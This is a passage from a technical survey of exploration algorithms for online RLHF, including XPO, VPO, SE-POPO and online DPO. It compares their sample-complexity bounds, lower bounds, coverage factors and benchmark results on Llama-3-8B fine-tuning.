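At $C=1$ and $\beta\approx0.11$, the exponential is about 66,000, which multiplies the number of comparisons by more than 4 billion. The dependence on $\beta$ comes from the sampling scheme. The bonus compares the current policy with $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$, but the data contain only pairs from the learner's own policies, so a proof has to bound the density ratio of $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ to those policies. This ratio can be as large as $\kappa e^{2C/\beta}$, whose square root is $\sqrt\kappa\,e^{C/\beta}$. XPO avoids this factor by including the baseline in every pair.

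Cen and colleagues also simulated a bandit with 10 actions. Over 50 runs, a suitable $\alpha$ gave slightly higher regret than plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 iterations, but lower regret in the long run. Rewards lay between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ was 1, so no density ratio between the optimum and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ exceeded 2.72. The simulation therefore doesn't test the hard case, in which $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ almost never gives the best response.

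A third algorithm from the same month, *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024), or SELM, also adds an optimism term to the reward-fitting loss, solves the inner maximization in closed form and trains the policy directly. Cen and colleagues interpret SELM and XPO as VPO with different calibration policies. SELM has no sample complexity guarantee, but it improved the scores of Zephyr-7B-SFT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

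### Tests on language models

The first test of XPO, in the 2024 preprint, was small. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a model based on Llama-3-8B in three iterations, each time sampling a large batch of pairs from the current policy and labeling them with a trained preference model. The baseline was the same procedure with $\alpha=0$. After the first iteration, XPO was slightly behind the baseline on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. After the third, it was ahead on both, scoring 29.35 against 27.33 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 against 24.9 on Arena-Hard.

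Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points on these benchmarks, so differences of 2.0 and 2.3 points are weak evidence. They also compare XPO with an existing model trained on the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt. XPO generated a quarter as many responses and scored higher than that model on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 23.1) but lower on AlpacaEval 2 (29.35 against 31.7). The main text of the conference version omits the experiment and describes the focus of the work as "purely theoretical".

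*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method, DEPO, with XPO. DEPO represents each pair by the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses, and gives a larger bonus to pairs whose features are rare in the data so far. The comparison also includes POPO, an optimistic method whose bonus is the predicted chance that the policy's response beats the second response in the pair. In the chat test, all methods ran for three iterations from the same Llama-3-8B model. In the coding test, LiveCodeBench, they started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and the preferred program in each pair was the one that passed more test cases.

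| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Coding, easy | Coding, medium | Coding, hard | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 36.14 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 0.73 |
| XPO | 38.23 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 | 0.75 |
| POPO | 40.13 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 | 0.77 |
| DEPO | 41.56 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 | 0.81 |

XPO again beats online DPO by about two points on AlpacaEval 2, this time with reported uncertainties of 0.6 to 0.7. Zhang and colleagues had no reason to favor a competing method, so a small advantage on this benchmark is probably real. The advantage doesn't appear on MT-Bench, where XPO scored 8.21 and DPO 8.29, or on prompts like those in training, where XPO's win rate of 72.9% was within the uncertainty of DPO's 72.5%.

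The last column of the table comes closest to a direct measurement of coverage. It would be 1 if the feature differences of the compared pairs were spread evenly over all directions, and it is lower when a few directions dominate. XPO raises it only from 0.73 to 0.75. None of these tests measures whether a method finds good responses that the starting model almost never gives, which is the only case where the theory predicts a large advantage.

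Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of sampling pairs for DEPO. When both responses came from the current policy, the average reward after three iterations was 0.21 and the win rate was 92.5%. When one came from the previous policy and the other from the reference policy, the reward was −2.63 and the win rate was 91.7%. They suggest that comparisons with the reference policy become too easy to be informative. This is plausible once the model has improved a lot, and the worst-case argument for a fixed second response does not rule it out. However, the second scheme also used an older policy for the first response, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reference policy.

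The theory behind DEPO is less convincing than its test results. Zhang and colleagues assume that the average of $\psi\psi^\top$, where $\psi$ is the feature vector of a sampled pair, is at least $\gamma$ in every direction. They claim that regret from exploration is of order $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$, which they present as an improvement on the worst case of $d\sqrt T$. But they also assume that $\psi$ has length at most 1, so the averages over $d$ orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, and $\gamma$ cannot exceed $1/d$. The new bound is therefore at least $d\sqrt T$, which is no improvement on the worst case.

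### From whole responses to single steps

XPO's guarantee depends on trajectory coverability, which is a serious limitation outside text. In the left–right game with 20 moves, trajectory coverability is about a million, while state-action coverability is 2. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that uses state-action coverability instead, even though the learner sees only one reward or one preference label for a whole sequence of moves.

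Their algorithm fits two functions at once. One predicts the reward of each step, and the other predicts the total reward still to come. The learner chooses the pair that maximizes

$$\lambda\cdot(\text{predicted value at the start})-(\text{Bellman loss})-(\text{loss on the observed outcomes}),$$

where $\lambda$ controls the optimism and the Bellman loss measures how inconsistent the two functions are with each other. To collect data, the learner follows its new policy for the first $h$ steps and a fixed reference policy afterwards, once for each $h$ from 1 to $H$. Varying the switching point helps it attribute the final outcome to individual steps.

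With preference labels, the second sequence in each pair again comes entirely from the reference policy. The learner also subtracts the average predicted reward of the reference sequences from the predicted value, since comparisons reveal only differences. For both kinds of feedback, the number of episodes is of order

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{st}}\,H^3\,\log N}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ is state-action coverability and $N$ measures the size of the function classes. In the game with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the part before $\log N$ is 1.6 million, while $C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$ with trajectory coverability is about 105 million. With 40 moves, the figures are 12.8 million and about 110 trillion.

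For language models, the two coefficients are equal, so the change brings no benefit and adds a factor of $H^3$, which is a million for a response of 100 tokens. The method also needs a completeness assumption, which XPO does not, and a max–min optimization that is hard to carry out. When transitions are deterministic, as in text, Chen and colleagues have a simpler version for numerical outcome rewards that avoids both problems. It fits a single value function and derives the reward from it, much as DPO derives the reward from the policy, but it introduces a factor of $H^4$.

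Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward first and exploring afterwards can fail completely. The learner can get stuck in a region where its data never correct the fitted reward, however many episodes it collects.

They also show that some coefficients that guarantee efficient learning from step-by-step rewards do not guarantee it from a single outcome. Under bounded coverability, seeing only the total reward increases the number of episodes needed by at most a factor of about $H$. But they construct two-step problems with $d$-dimensional rewards that a learner can solve in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if it sees each step's reward, and that require a number of episodes exponential in $d$ if it sees only the total. Guarantees that rely on a simple form of the reward can fail because a sum of simple step rewards may be hard to learn from its total. Coverability depends only on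 which states and actions the policies reach, so seeing only the total reward does not change it.

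## Factors exponential in the reward range, and algorithms that avoid them

XPO's sample complexity bound multiplies coverability by $e^{4R_{\max}}$, which is about 55 at $R_{\max}=1$ and 485 million at $R_{\max}=5$. A range of 5 is realistic, since it means the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time. On questions with a single correct answer, the right response may win even more often.

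### What a lopsided label reveals

The factor comes from the shape of the sigmoid. Its slope, $\sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, is the change in win probability per unit of reward gap. It falls quickly as the gap grows:

| Reward gap | Win probability | Slope | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 20 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 0.0066 | about 600 |
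| 10 | 99.9955% | 0.000045 | about 88,000 |

At a reward gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and only the frequency of these wins distinguishes a gap of 10 from a gap of 11.

Let $\Delta$ be the true reward gap of a pair and $\hat\Delta$ the predicted one, both between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The slope on this interval is at least $\tfrac14e^{-R_{\max}}$, a bound that Zhang and colleagues also use in their analysis of DEPO. Hence

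$$|\hat\Delta-\Delta|\;\le\;4e^{R_{\max}}\,\big|\sigma(\hat\Delta)-\sigma(\Delta)\big|.$$

Fitting the labels makes the mean squared error in win probability of order $\log|\Pi|/n$. The mean squared error in reward can therefore be $e^{2R_{\max}}$ times as large, up to a constant. A coverage coefficient $C$ then transfers this error to the policies that matter, so the bound on the number of comparisons is of order

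$$n\approx\frac{C\,e^{2R_{\max}}\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

XPO's theorem has a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which becomes $e^{4R_{\max}}$ when squared. This conversion has only $e^{R_{\max}}$ before squaring, so the slope explains half of the exponent. The labels themselves account for an even smaller exponent, because the last column of the table grows like $e^{\text{gap}}$. The conversion ignores that the observed frequency of upsets fluctuates less when upsets are rare.

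Even a factor of $e^{R_{\max}}$ is unavoidable only if the learner has to measure large reward gaps. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 9 and 10. The second and third beat the first 99.988% and 99.995% of the time. Learning which of those two is better with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 labels from comparisons with the first response, but only 11 from comparing the two directly.

### Exploring by win probability

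Xie and colleagues left open whether a sample-efficient algorithm could handle a large reward range. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, answer yes with their algorithm, SE-POPO. It changes both the exploration bonus and the sampler, their term for the policy that supplies the second response.

The inner routine, POPO, keeps the sampler $\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}$ fixed for $T$ rounds. XPO's bonus favours policies with a large implied gain in reward. POPO's bonus is the predicted probability that the policy's response beats the sampler's:

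$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\right)\right].$$

Labels measure win probabilities directly, so an analysis in these terms never divides by the slope. Let $y^\star$ be the response with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues bound how much less often POPO's responses beat the sampler than $y^\star$ does, summed over rounds, by a quantity of order

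$$\sqrt{d\,T\,\log\tfrac{T}{d}\,\log\tfrac{N}{\delta}}\;+\;\beta\,T\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^\star)}.$$

$N$ is the number of candidate rewards, and $d$ is the dimension of a linear model of the win probabilities. The logarithm in the second term is 6.9 in the toy case, and it is averaged over prompts if there are several.

Low regret in win probability is not enough if the sampler is weak. In the example with rewards 0, 9 and 10, a policy that always gives the 9 loses only 0.00008 in win probability against the worst response, but it loses 1 in reward. The two kinds of loss are comparable when the sampler is good. If $y$ is at most 1 better than the sampler's response $y'$, then

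$$r(y^\star)-r(y)\;\le\;20R_{\max}\big[P(y^\star\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big].$$

SE-POPO improves its sampler over $\lceil R_{\max}\rceil$ intervals. It starts with $\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and in each interval it runs POPO and uses the uniform mixture of the resulting policies as the next sampler. Suppose the best response has a reward 10 higher than the sampler's response, so it wins 99.995% of comparisons between them. A response whose win probability is within one percentage point of that wins at least about 99% of the time, so its reward is at least about 4.6 higher than the sampler's. The proof requires a gain of only 1 per interval, so about $R_{\max}$ intervals bring the sampler's reward within 1 of the optimum on most draws.

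The total number of comparisons is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The final error contains three factors of $R_{\max}$, which come from the inequality above, from adding up errors over the intervals, and from the reward that a bad sampler can lose. Squaring their product gives $R_{\max}^6$, and the number of intervals contributes a seventh factor. At $R_{\max}=5$, $R_{\max}^7$ is about 78,000, compared with 485 million in the older bound. At $R_{\max}=10$, it is 10 million, compared with $2\times10^{17}$. Part of this improvement arises because the older bound is loose. For reward ranges between about 1.6 and 6.6, $R_{\max}^7$ is larger than the $e^{2R_{\max}}$ from the slope argument.

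The bound still depends on coverage through $d$. The linear model assumes that win probabilities are linear, and rewards linear in known features do not generally satisfy it, because the sigmoid turns a linear reward gap into a nonlinear win probability. This $d$ therefore need not equal the $d$ in the linear-reward bounds for XPO and VPO.

For general preference models, Chen and colleagues replace $d$ with a preference-based generalized eluder coefficient, a relative of the SEC. It is the smallest $d'$ for which the prediction errors on new pairs, summed over rounds, never exceed

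$$\sqrt{d'\cdot(\text{total squared error on earlier pairs})}+\sqrt{d'\,T}.$$

These errors are all measured in win probability. Since the sampler is fixed during each interval, this coefficient, like the SEC for XPO, is at most of order $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log T$. The new algorithm's bound has no factor exponential in the reward range, but it still depends on coverage.

The guarantee is for unregularized expected reward. It requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$, so it does not cover the regularized objective at a fixed $\beta$ such as 0.11.

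### Tests of the bonus and of the sampler

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3-8B model in three iterations, using labels from a trained reward model. They used the same reward model to determine the win rates in the first two columns, while the public benchmarks used other judges.

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
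| Online DPO | 72.4 | 91.3 | 36.1 | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.0 | 91.8 | 38.2 | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3 | 92.4 | 40.1 | 8.39 |

These results provide little evidence about the climbing sampler, because in the version that Chen and colleagues ran, all three methods drew both responses from the current policy and differed only in the loss. SE-POPO also used a simplified bonus that avoids sampling extra responses during training. Like XPO's bonus, it lowers the probability of responses already drawn, but the sigmoid limits its size.

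SE-POPO's four-point advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is probably overstated, because Chen and colleagues used AlpacaEval results to choose the bonus weights. The advantage is one point on held-out prompts. SE-POPO's answers were also about 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, since lowering the probability of sampled responses can favour longer ones.

The later comparison by Zhang and colleagues is weak evidence that XPO's advantage replicates. Its AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO, XPO and POPO are within 0.04 points of those Chen and colleagues had already published. Independent training runs would rarely agree so closely, given the uncertainties of 0.6 to 0.7 points for DPO and XPO.

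A separate experiment compared two samplers for DPO without any bonus. One drew both responses from the latest policy, and the other drew the second response from the initial model. Their average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09, respectively, after two iterations. After three, they were −0.02 and −2.63, with win rates against the initial model of 91.2% and 89.4%. The published table has the two final rewards swapped, apparently by mistake, since the main DPO result is also −0.02 and the discussion describes the initial model as the worse sampler.

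This fits the sigmoid argument well. The two policies differ by 2.6 in average reward but by less than two percentage points in how often they beat the initial model. Comparisons with that model would therefore give a learner little information about which policy is better. However, the results include no uncertainty estimates, and the experiment does not test the theorem's schedule of intervals.

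### Lower bounds for two ways of choosing pairs

Some of the exponential dependence on the reward range is unavoidable for the older sampling schemes. Li and Yan (2025) prove this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, using two bandit problems with three responses and no prompts.

Their lower bound for VPO concerns $R_{\max}/\beta$. Response $a_0$ has a reward of 1, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ have rewards of 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the calibration policy, against which VPO's bonus measures gains, puts more than half of its probability on $a_0$. The failure develops in three steps:

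1. With probability 4/9, the first pair does not contain $a_0$, so its label reveals nothing about that response.
2. The bonus favours large gains over the calibration policy. VPO therefore estimates the reward of $a_0$ as 0 and that of $a_1$ or $a_2$ as $R_{\max}$.
3. The next policy gives $a_0$ a probability below $e^{-R_{\max}/\beta}$. VPO draws both responses from this policy, so it will probably miss $a_0$ again.

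With probability at least 0.16, the policy stays at least 1/2 below the optimum until round $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}/2$. For $R_{\max}=1$, that is about 4,400 rounds at $\beta=0.11$ and more than $10^{21}$ at $\beta=0.02$. The factor $e^{C/\beta}$ in VPO's regret bound is therefore not just an artefact of the proof, although the example depends on an unfavourable calibration policy.

The lower bound for XPO's sampling scheme concerns $R_{\max}$ itself. It uses three responses, $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$, with rewards of 0, $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}-2$ respectively. The reference policy picks $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/\kappa$ each, and $a_0$ otherwise. If the second response always comes from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, it is usually $a_0$, which loses to both others almost every time, so the learner gets almost no evidence that $a_1$ is better than $a_2$.

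For $\beta\le1$ and $\kappa\le e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, Li and Yan prove that with probability at least 1/64 the policy remains at least 0.01 below the optimum until round

$$\min\{\kappa,\;e^{R_{\max}}/2\}.$$

At $R_{\max}=10$ and $\kappa=100{,}000$, this is about 11,000 rounds, whereas a majority vote over three direct comparisons of $a_1$ and $a_2$ would be right 96% of the time.

This result does not conflict with XPO's theorem. The example has a coverability of at most 3, and at $R_{\max}=10$ the theorem guarantees a shortfall of 0.01 only after more than $10^{21}$ comparisons, which leaves a very large gap between the lower bound and the theorem. Li and Yan also infer that XPO's regret must grow at least linearly with $\kappa$, but their result supports this only up to $\kappa=e^{R_{\max}}/2$. For larger $\kappa$, the reward range sets the limit, which is consistent with the absence of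 $\kappa$ from XPO's theorem.

### Comparing each policy with its predecessor

Li and Yan propose updating the opponent every round. In round $t$, the learner compares a response from $\pi_{t-1}$ with one from $\pi_t$. It then fits a reward with a bonus for the gain over $\pi_t$, and the optimal policy for that reward becomes $\pi_{t+1}$. The bonus favours responses whose advantage over the current policy is uncertain, and the next pair tests that advantage. In the example with $a_1$ and $a_2$, once the policy splits its probability equally between them, about half of the pairs contain both.

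For $A$ possible responses, the regret is at most of order

$$\big(\tau+\kappa^{\beta}\,T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}\big)\cdot\mathrm{poly}(A,R_{\max},\log T).$$

The parameters $\tau$ and $\kappa$ describe how far $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ disagrees with the rewards. If one response is better than another by at least $\log\tau$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ must generate the better one at least $1/\kappa$ times as often as the worse one. In the toy case with $\tau=1$, $\kappa$ is 999, but $\kappa^\beta$ is only about 2.1.

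Poor coverage by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ therefore increases the bound much less when $\beta$ is small. But the bound is polynomial only if $\kappa$ is treated as a separate parameter. If $\kappa=e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, then $\kappa^\beta=e^{R_{\max}}$, and the bound is again exponential in $R_{\max}$.

The regret also grows faster than $\sqrt T$. The corresponding sample complexity scales as $1/\varepsilon^{2+\beta}$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 1.7 times as large as $1/\varepsilon^2$ when $\beta=0.11$ and 100 times as large when $\beta=1$. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factor always requires a slower rate of this kind. SE-POPO's $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate does not refute the conjecture, because its guarantee requires $\beta$ to vanish.

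Li and Yan report no experiments, and their theorem does not usefully apply to language models. It covers a setting without prompts, treats every response as unrelated to the others, and contains a power of $A$, where $A$ is about $10^{470}$ for 100-token responses.

### Costs of the opponent and costs of coverage

The sample bounds for the four algorithms separate the two costs:

| Algorithm | Source of the second response | Factor for reward range | Factor for coverage |
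|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Reference policy | $e^{4R_{\max}}$ | $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ |
| VPO | Current policy | $e^{4C+2C/\beta}$ | $d$ times a density ratio |
| SE-POPO | Output of the previous interval | $R_{\max}^7$ | $d$ or the eluder coefficient |
| Li and Yan's algorithm | Previous policy | Polynomial, plus powers of $\tau$ and $\kappa^\beta$ | A power of $A$ |

Choosing better opponents removes most of the exponential factors, so those factors came from how the algorithms chose their comparisons, and loose proofs made them worse. Updating the opponent does not alone guarantee a polynomial bound. DEPO updates its sampler in blocks and measures regret in win probability, but Zhang and colleagues set its theoretical confidence width by dividing by the smallest slope, which reintroduces an exponential factor.

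No choice of opponent removes the coverage factor. In the search for one good response among 1,000 unrelated ones, no reward gap exceeds 1, so every comparison with the good response is informative. But the learner still has to find that response first.

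## Sampling from the current policy without an exploration bonus

Online DPO repeatedly samples from its current policy and fits the labels, and has no mechanism for favoring untried responses. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail for a number of rounds exponential in $1/\beta$. Several other theorems guarantee fast learning without an exploration bonus. They are compatible with this result because each either assumes good coverage or contains a constant that becomes very large when $\beta$ is small. Rewards in this section lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

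### When the better response never comes up

The negative result holds even when there are only two possible responses. For every $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the optimum. That is only about 6 rounds at $\beta=0.05$ and 260 at $\beta=0.02$, but about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$ and 36 billion at $\beta=0.005$.

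The construction gives the better response a tiny probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Suppose $\beta=0.01$, A has reward 0, B has reward 1, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)=e^{-12.5}$, or about 3.7 in a million. The optimal policy almost always answers B and has a value of 0.875, while $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ has a value of almost 0. A learner that still samples from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ draws about 268,000 responses in 134,000 rounds and has a 37% chance of never drawing B.

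Every label then comes from comparing A with itself. The DPO loss is the same for every policy, so training does not change the model. XPO's bonus would break the tie in favour of B. Coverability is at most 2 here, while the concentrability of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is about 268,000.

According to Xie and colleagues, the same conclusion holds for offline DPO and for iterative DPO, which collects pairs in large batches. Online DPO fails here even though it trains on fresh responses. Xie and colleagues therefore distinguish this failure from a more familiar explanation of why offline DPO does worse than online methods, which is that its responses do not come from the model being trained.

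Online DPO can fail even when $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ has good coverage. Suppose $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives A and B probability 1/2 each, and $\Pi$ contains the optimal policies for all rewards between 0 and 1. If the first comparison of A with B favours A, DPO fits the largest possible reward gap in favour of A. The learner then gets stuck much as VPO does in Li and Yan's lower bound, and the average wait before it samples B again is exponential in $1/\beta$.

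Drawing the second response from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ prevents this failure. A large first batch also prevents it, because a single misleading label has little influence in a large batch. The positive theorems use one of these two methods.

### Why small reward errors cost so little

These theorems rely on a property of the KL-regularized objective that ordinary reward maximization lacks. Let $\hat r$ be a fitted reward, $\hat\pi$ its optimal policy and $e=\hat r-r$ the error. By the closed form, $\pi^*$ is $\hat\pi$ reweighted by $e^{-e/\beta}$. Since the shortfall in value is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, it follows that

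$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e]+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[e^{-e/\beta}\big].$$

When the errors are small compared with $\beta$, the right-hand side is approximately the variance of $e$ under $\hat\pi$ divided by $2\beta$, so halving the errors cuts the shortfall to a quarter. The mean squared error of a fitted reward shrinks like $\log N/n$, where $N$ is the number of candidate rewards. With good coverage, the shortfall therefore shrinks like $\log N/(\beta n)$. Reaching a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons, instead of the $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ from bandit analyses.

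Large errors behave differently depending on their sign. If $\hat r$ overestimates every response, then $e\ge0$, and the inequalities $\log z\le z-1$ and $e^{-u}\le1-u+u^2/2$ give

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e^2].$$

The average on the right is over the learner's own responses, which it can sample and label. No density ratio appears.

An underestimated response has a weight of $e^{|e|/\beta}$ in the exact formula. In the toy case, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)=0.001$ and $\beta\approx0.11$, a learner that assigns A and B equal rewards underestimates B by 1. B then has a weight of about 9,000, which outweighs its probability of 0.001 and produces the shortfall of 0.25. The quadratic formula $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e^2]/(2\beta)$ gives only 0.005. The learner's data barely reflect this mistake because the learner almost never samples B.

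If no response is underestimated by more than $\beta$, the shortfall is at most $0.72\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e^2]/\beta$. The learner can meet this condition with data that cover every response well, or use an optimistic bonus, which makes the condition unnecessary.

### Two-stage sampling and an additive coverage cost

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, were the first to use this quadratic dependence to prove a $1/\varepsilon$ rate for RLHF. Their algorithm has no bonus and only two stages:

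1. The learner labels $m$ pairs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, fits a reward and computes its optimal policy $\hat\pi_0$.
2. It collects $n$ more pairs with $\hat\pi_0$, refits the reward on all the data and returns the new optimal policy.

The theorem measures coverage by a coefficient $D^2$. For any two candidate rewards, $D^2$ bounds the squared difference on a single response relative to the mean squared difference under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, even after subtracting any function of the prompt. In the toy case it is 1,000, because two rewards may differ only on B. Apart from constants, the theorem requires

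$$m\approx\frac{D^2}{\beta^2}\,e^{R_{\max}}\log N,\qquad n\approx\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\,e^{R_{\max}}\log N.$$

Coverage appears only in $m$, which does not depend on the target accuracy. After the first stage, the mean squared error on reference pairs is about $\beta^2/D^2$, so the definition of $D^2$ implies that the error on every response is at most about $\beta$. With errors of that size, the probabilities under $\hat\pi_0$ and $\pi^*$ differ by only a constant factor. Zhao and colleagues bound the relevant density ratios by $e^4$, or about 55. The second batch therefore covers the optimal policy well regardless of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the shortfall shrinks at the fast rate.

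At $\varepsilon=0.01$ in the toy case, $D^2/\beta^2$ is about 83,000 and $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ is about 910. A bound that multiplied the two factors, $D^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$, would give 910,000. The coverage term, $D^2/\beta^2$, dominates until $\varepsilon$ falls below $\beta/D^2$, or about 0.0001. For any target looser than $\beta$, the additive form is worse than the multiplicative one, because the learner must still reduce its error to about $\beta$, which is more accuracy than the target requires.

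A second theorem gives a multiplicative bound of order $C/(\beta\varepsilon)$, again times $e^{R_{\max}}\log N$, where $C$ is the local coverage coefficient of Song and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether local coverage is enough for an additive bound.

$D^2$ can exceed global density-ratio coverage, although they describe it as never larger. Their claim holds only in special cases, such as a single prompt. $D^2$ compares the error on one prompt with an average over all prompts. If the toy prompt occurs once in 100 and rewards on different prompts are unrelated, the largest density ratio stays at 1,000 but $D^2$ rises to 100,000. With many unrelated prompts, the first stage can therefore need many more samples than one would expect from the density ratios. If rewards share structure across prompts, $D^2$ can be much smaller.

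Their lower bound is of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{\log N}{\beta\varepsilon},\;\frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

for problems with a constant coverage coefficient. It shows that the second stage has the right order when $\varepsilon<\beta$, but it doesn't say whether the first stage needs as many as $D^2/\beta^2$ comparisons. It also limits what the fast rate can achieve for plain expected reward. To approximate that objective, $\beta$ has to shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and then $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ again.

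In a simulation with five responses and ten-dimensional features, Zhao and colleagues compared the two-stage scheme, with $m=n$, to sampling the same number of pairs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ alone. The two-stage scheme came much closer to the optimum in ten repetitions. With so few responses, the simulation gives little evidence about how many pairs the first stage needs when a good response is rare. A two-stage scheme is still attractive in practice because human annotators can label two large batches more easily than a stream of pairs from a constantly changing model.

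### Logarithmic regret with and without optimism

The same fast rate can give logarithmic regret if the learner updates every round. After $t$ rounds its squared error is of order $1/t$, so the regret of round $t$ is also of order $1/t$, and the sum over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$. Responses whose rewards the learner underestimates are again the difficulty.

The 2025 paper on logarithmic regret, by the same four researchers and Wei Xiong, uses optimism to remove the difficulty. Its learner receives numerical rewards and adds a bonus large enough to make every estimate an overestimate. The inequality for $e\ge0$ then bounds each round's regret by the squared error on the learner's own responses. Summing these errors gives regret of order $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,d\log(NT)$, where $d$ is the eluder dimension. This dimension is closely related to the SEC and measures how often new responses can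 reveal errors that the earlier data did not.

Wu and colleagues drop the bonus. In each round, their learner fits the most likely reward to all labels so far and plays the optimal policy for that estimate as it stands. They call this greedy sampling. The second response of each pair comes from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For Bradley–Terry labels, their proof gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le\frac{4}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

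This regret grows as slowly with $T$ as the optimistic algorithm's. For linear rewards, $d$ grows like $\log T$, so the bound is a power of $\log T$.

The theorem has an exponential factor in place of a coverage coefficient. The proof bounds each round's regret by the squared error under the optimal policy for some reward between the true one and the estimate. It then bounds this error by the error under the learner's own policy, multiplied by a density ratio. Both policies are optimal for bounded rewards, so each differs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, and the density ratio is at most $e^{2/\beta}$.

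At $\beta=1$, the factor in front of $d\log(NT/\delta)$ is about 80. At the toy value of $\beta\approx0.11$, it is about 8 billion. A learner that keeps using $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ has a regret of 0.25 per round, so the theorem's bound improves on this only when $T$ exceeds about 32 billion, even before counting $d$ and the logarithm. For general preferences, the exponent in the proof is $9/\beta$, which makes the factor about 130,000 at $\beta=1$ and more than $10^{39}$ at the toy value.

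Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential factor is fundamental, but their algorithm cannot avoid one if the bound must hold however the learner breaks ties. Consider again two responses with rewards 0 and 1, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)=e^{1-1/\beta}$. Until B first appears, every reward function fits the labels equally well, and a learner that chooses equal rewards stays at $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With probability about 37%, this lasts for $\tfrac12e^{1/\beta-1}$ rounds, each with regret of about $1.3\beta$. The total regret is of order $\beta e^{1/\beta}$, so the exponent can improve from $2/\beta$ to $1/\beta$ at best.

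In the same paper's offline theorem, the dependence on coverage of $\pi^*$ is also in the exponential factor. Maximum likelihood without pessimism reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ with $\tfrac{6}{\beta}e^{2/\beta+1}\,C\log(N/\delta)/\varepsilon$ comparisons. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, not $\pi^*$, so it equals 1 if the data come from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In the toy case, the bound is about $10^{10}/\varepsilon$ before the logarithm. The offline bound with a chi-square penalty is of order $810/\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller unless $\varepsilon$ is below roughly $10^{-7}$.

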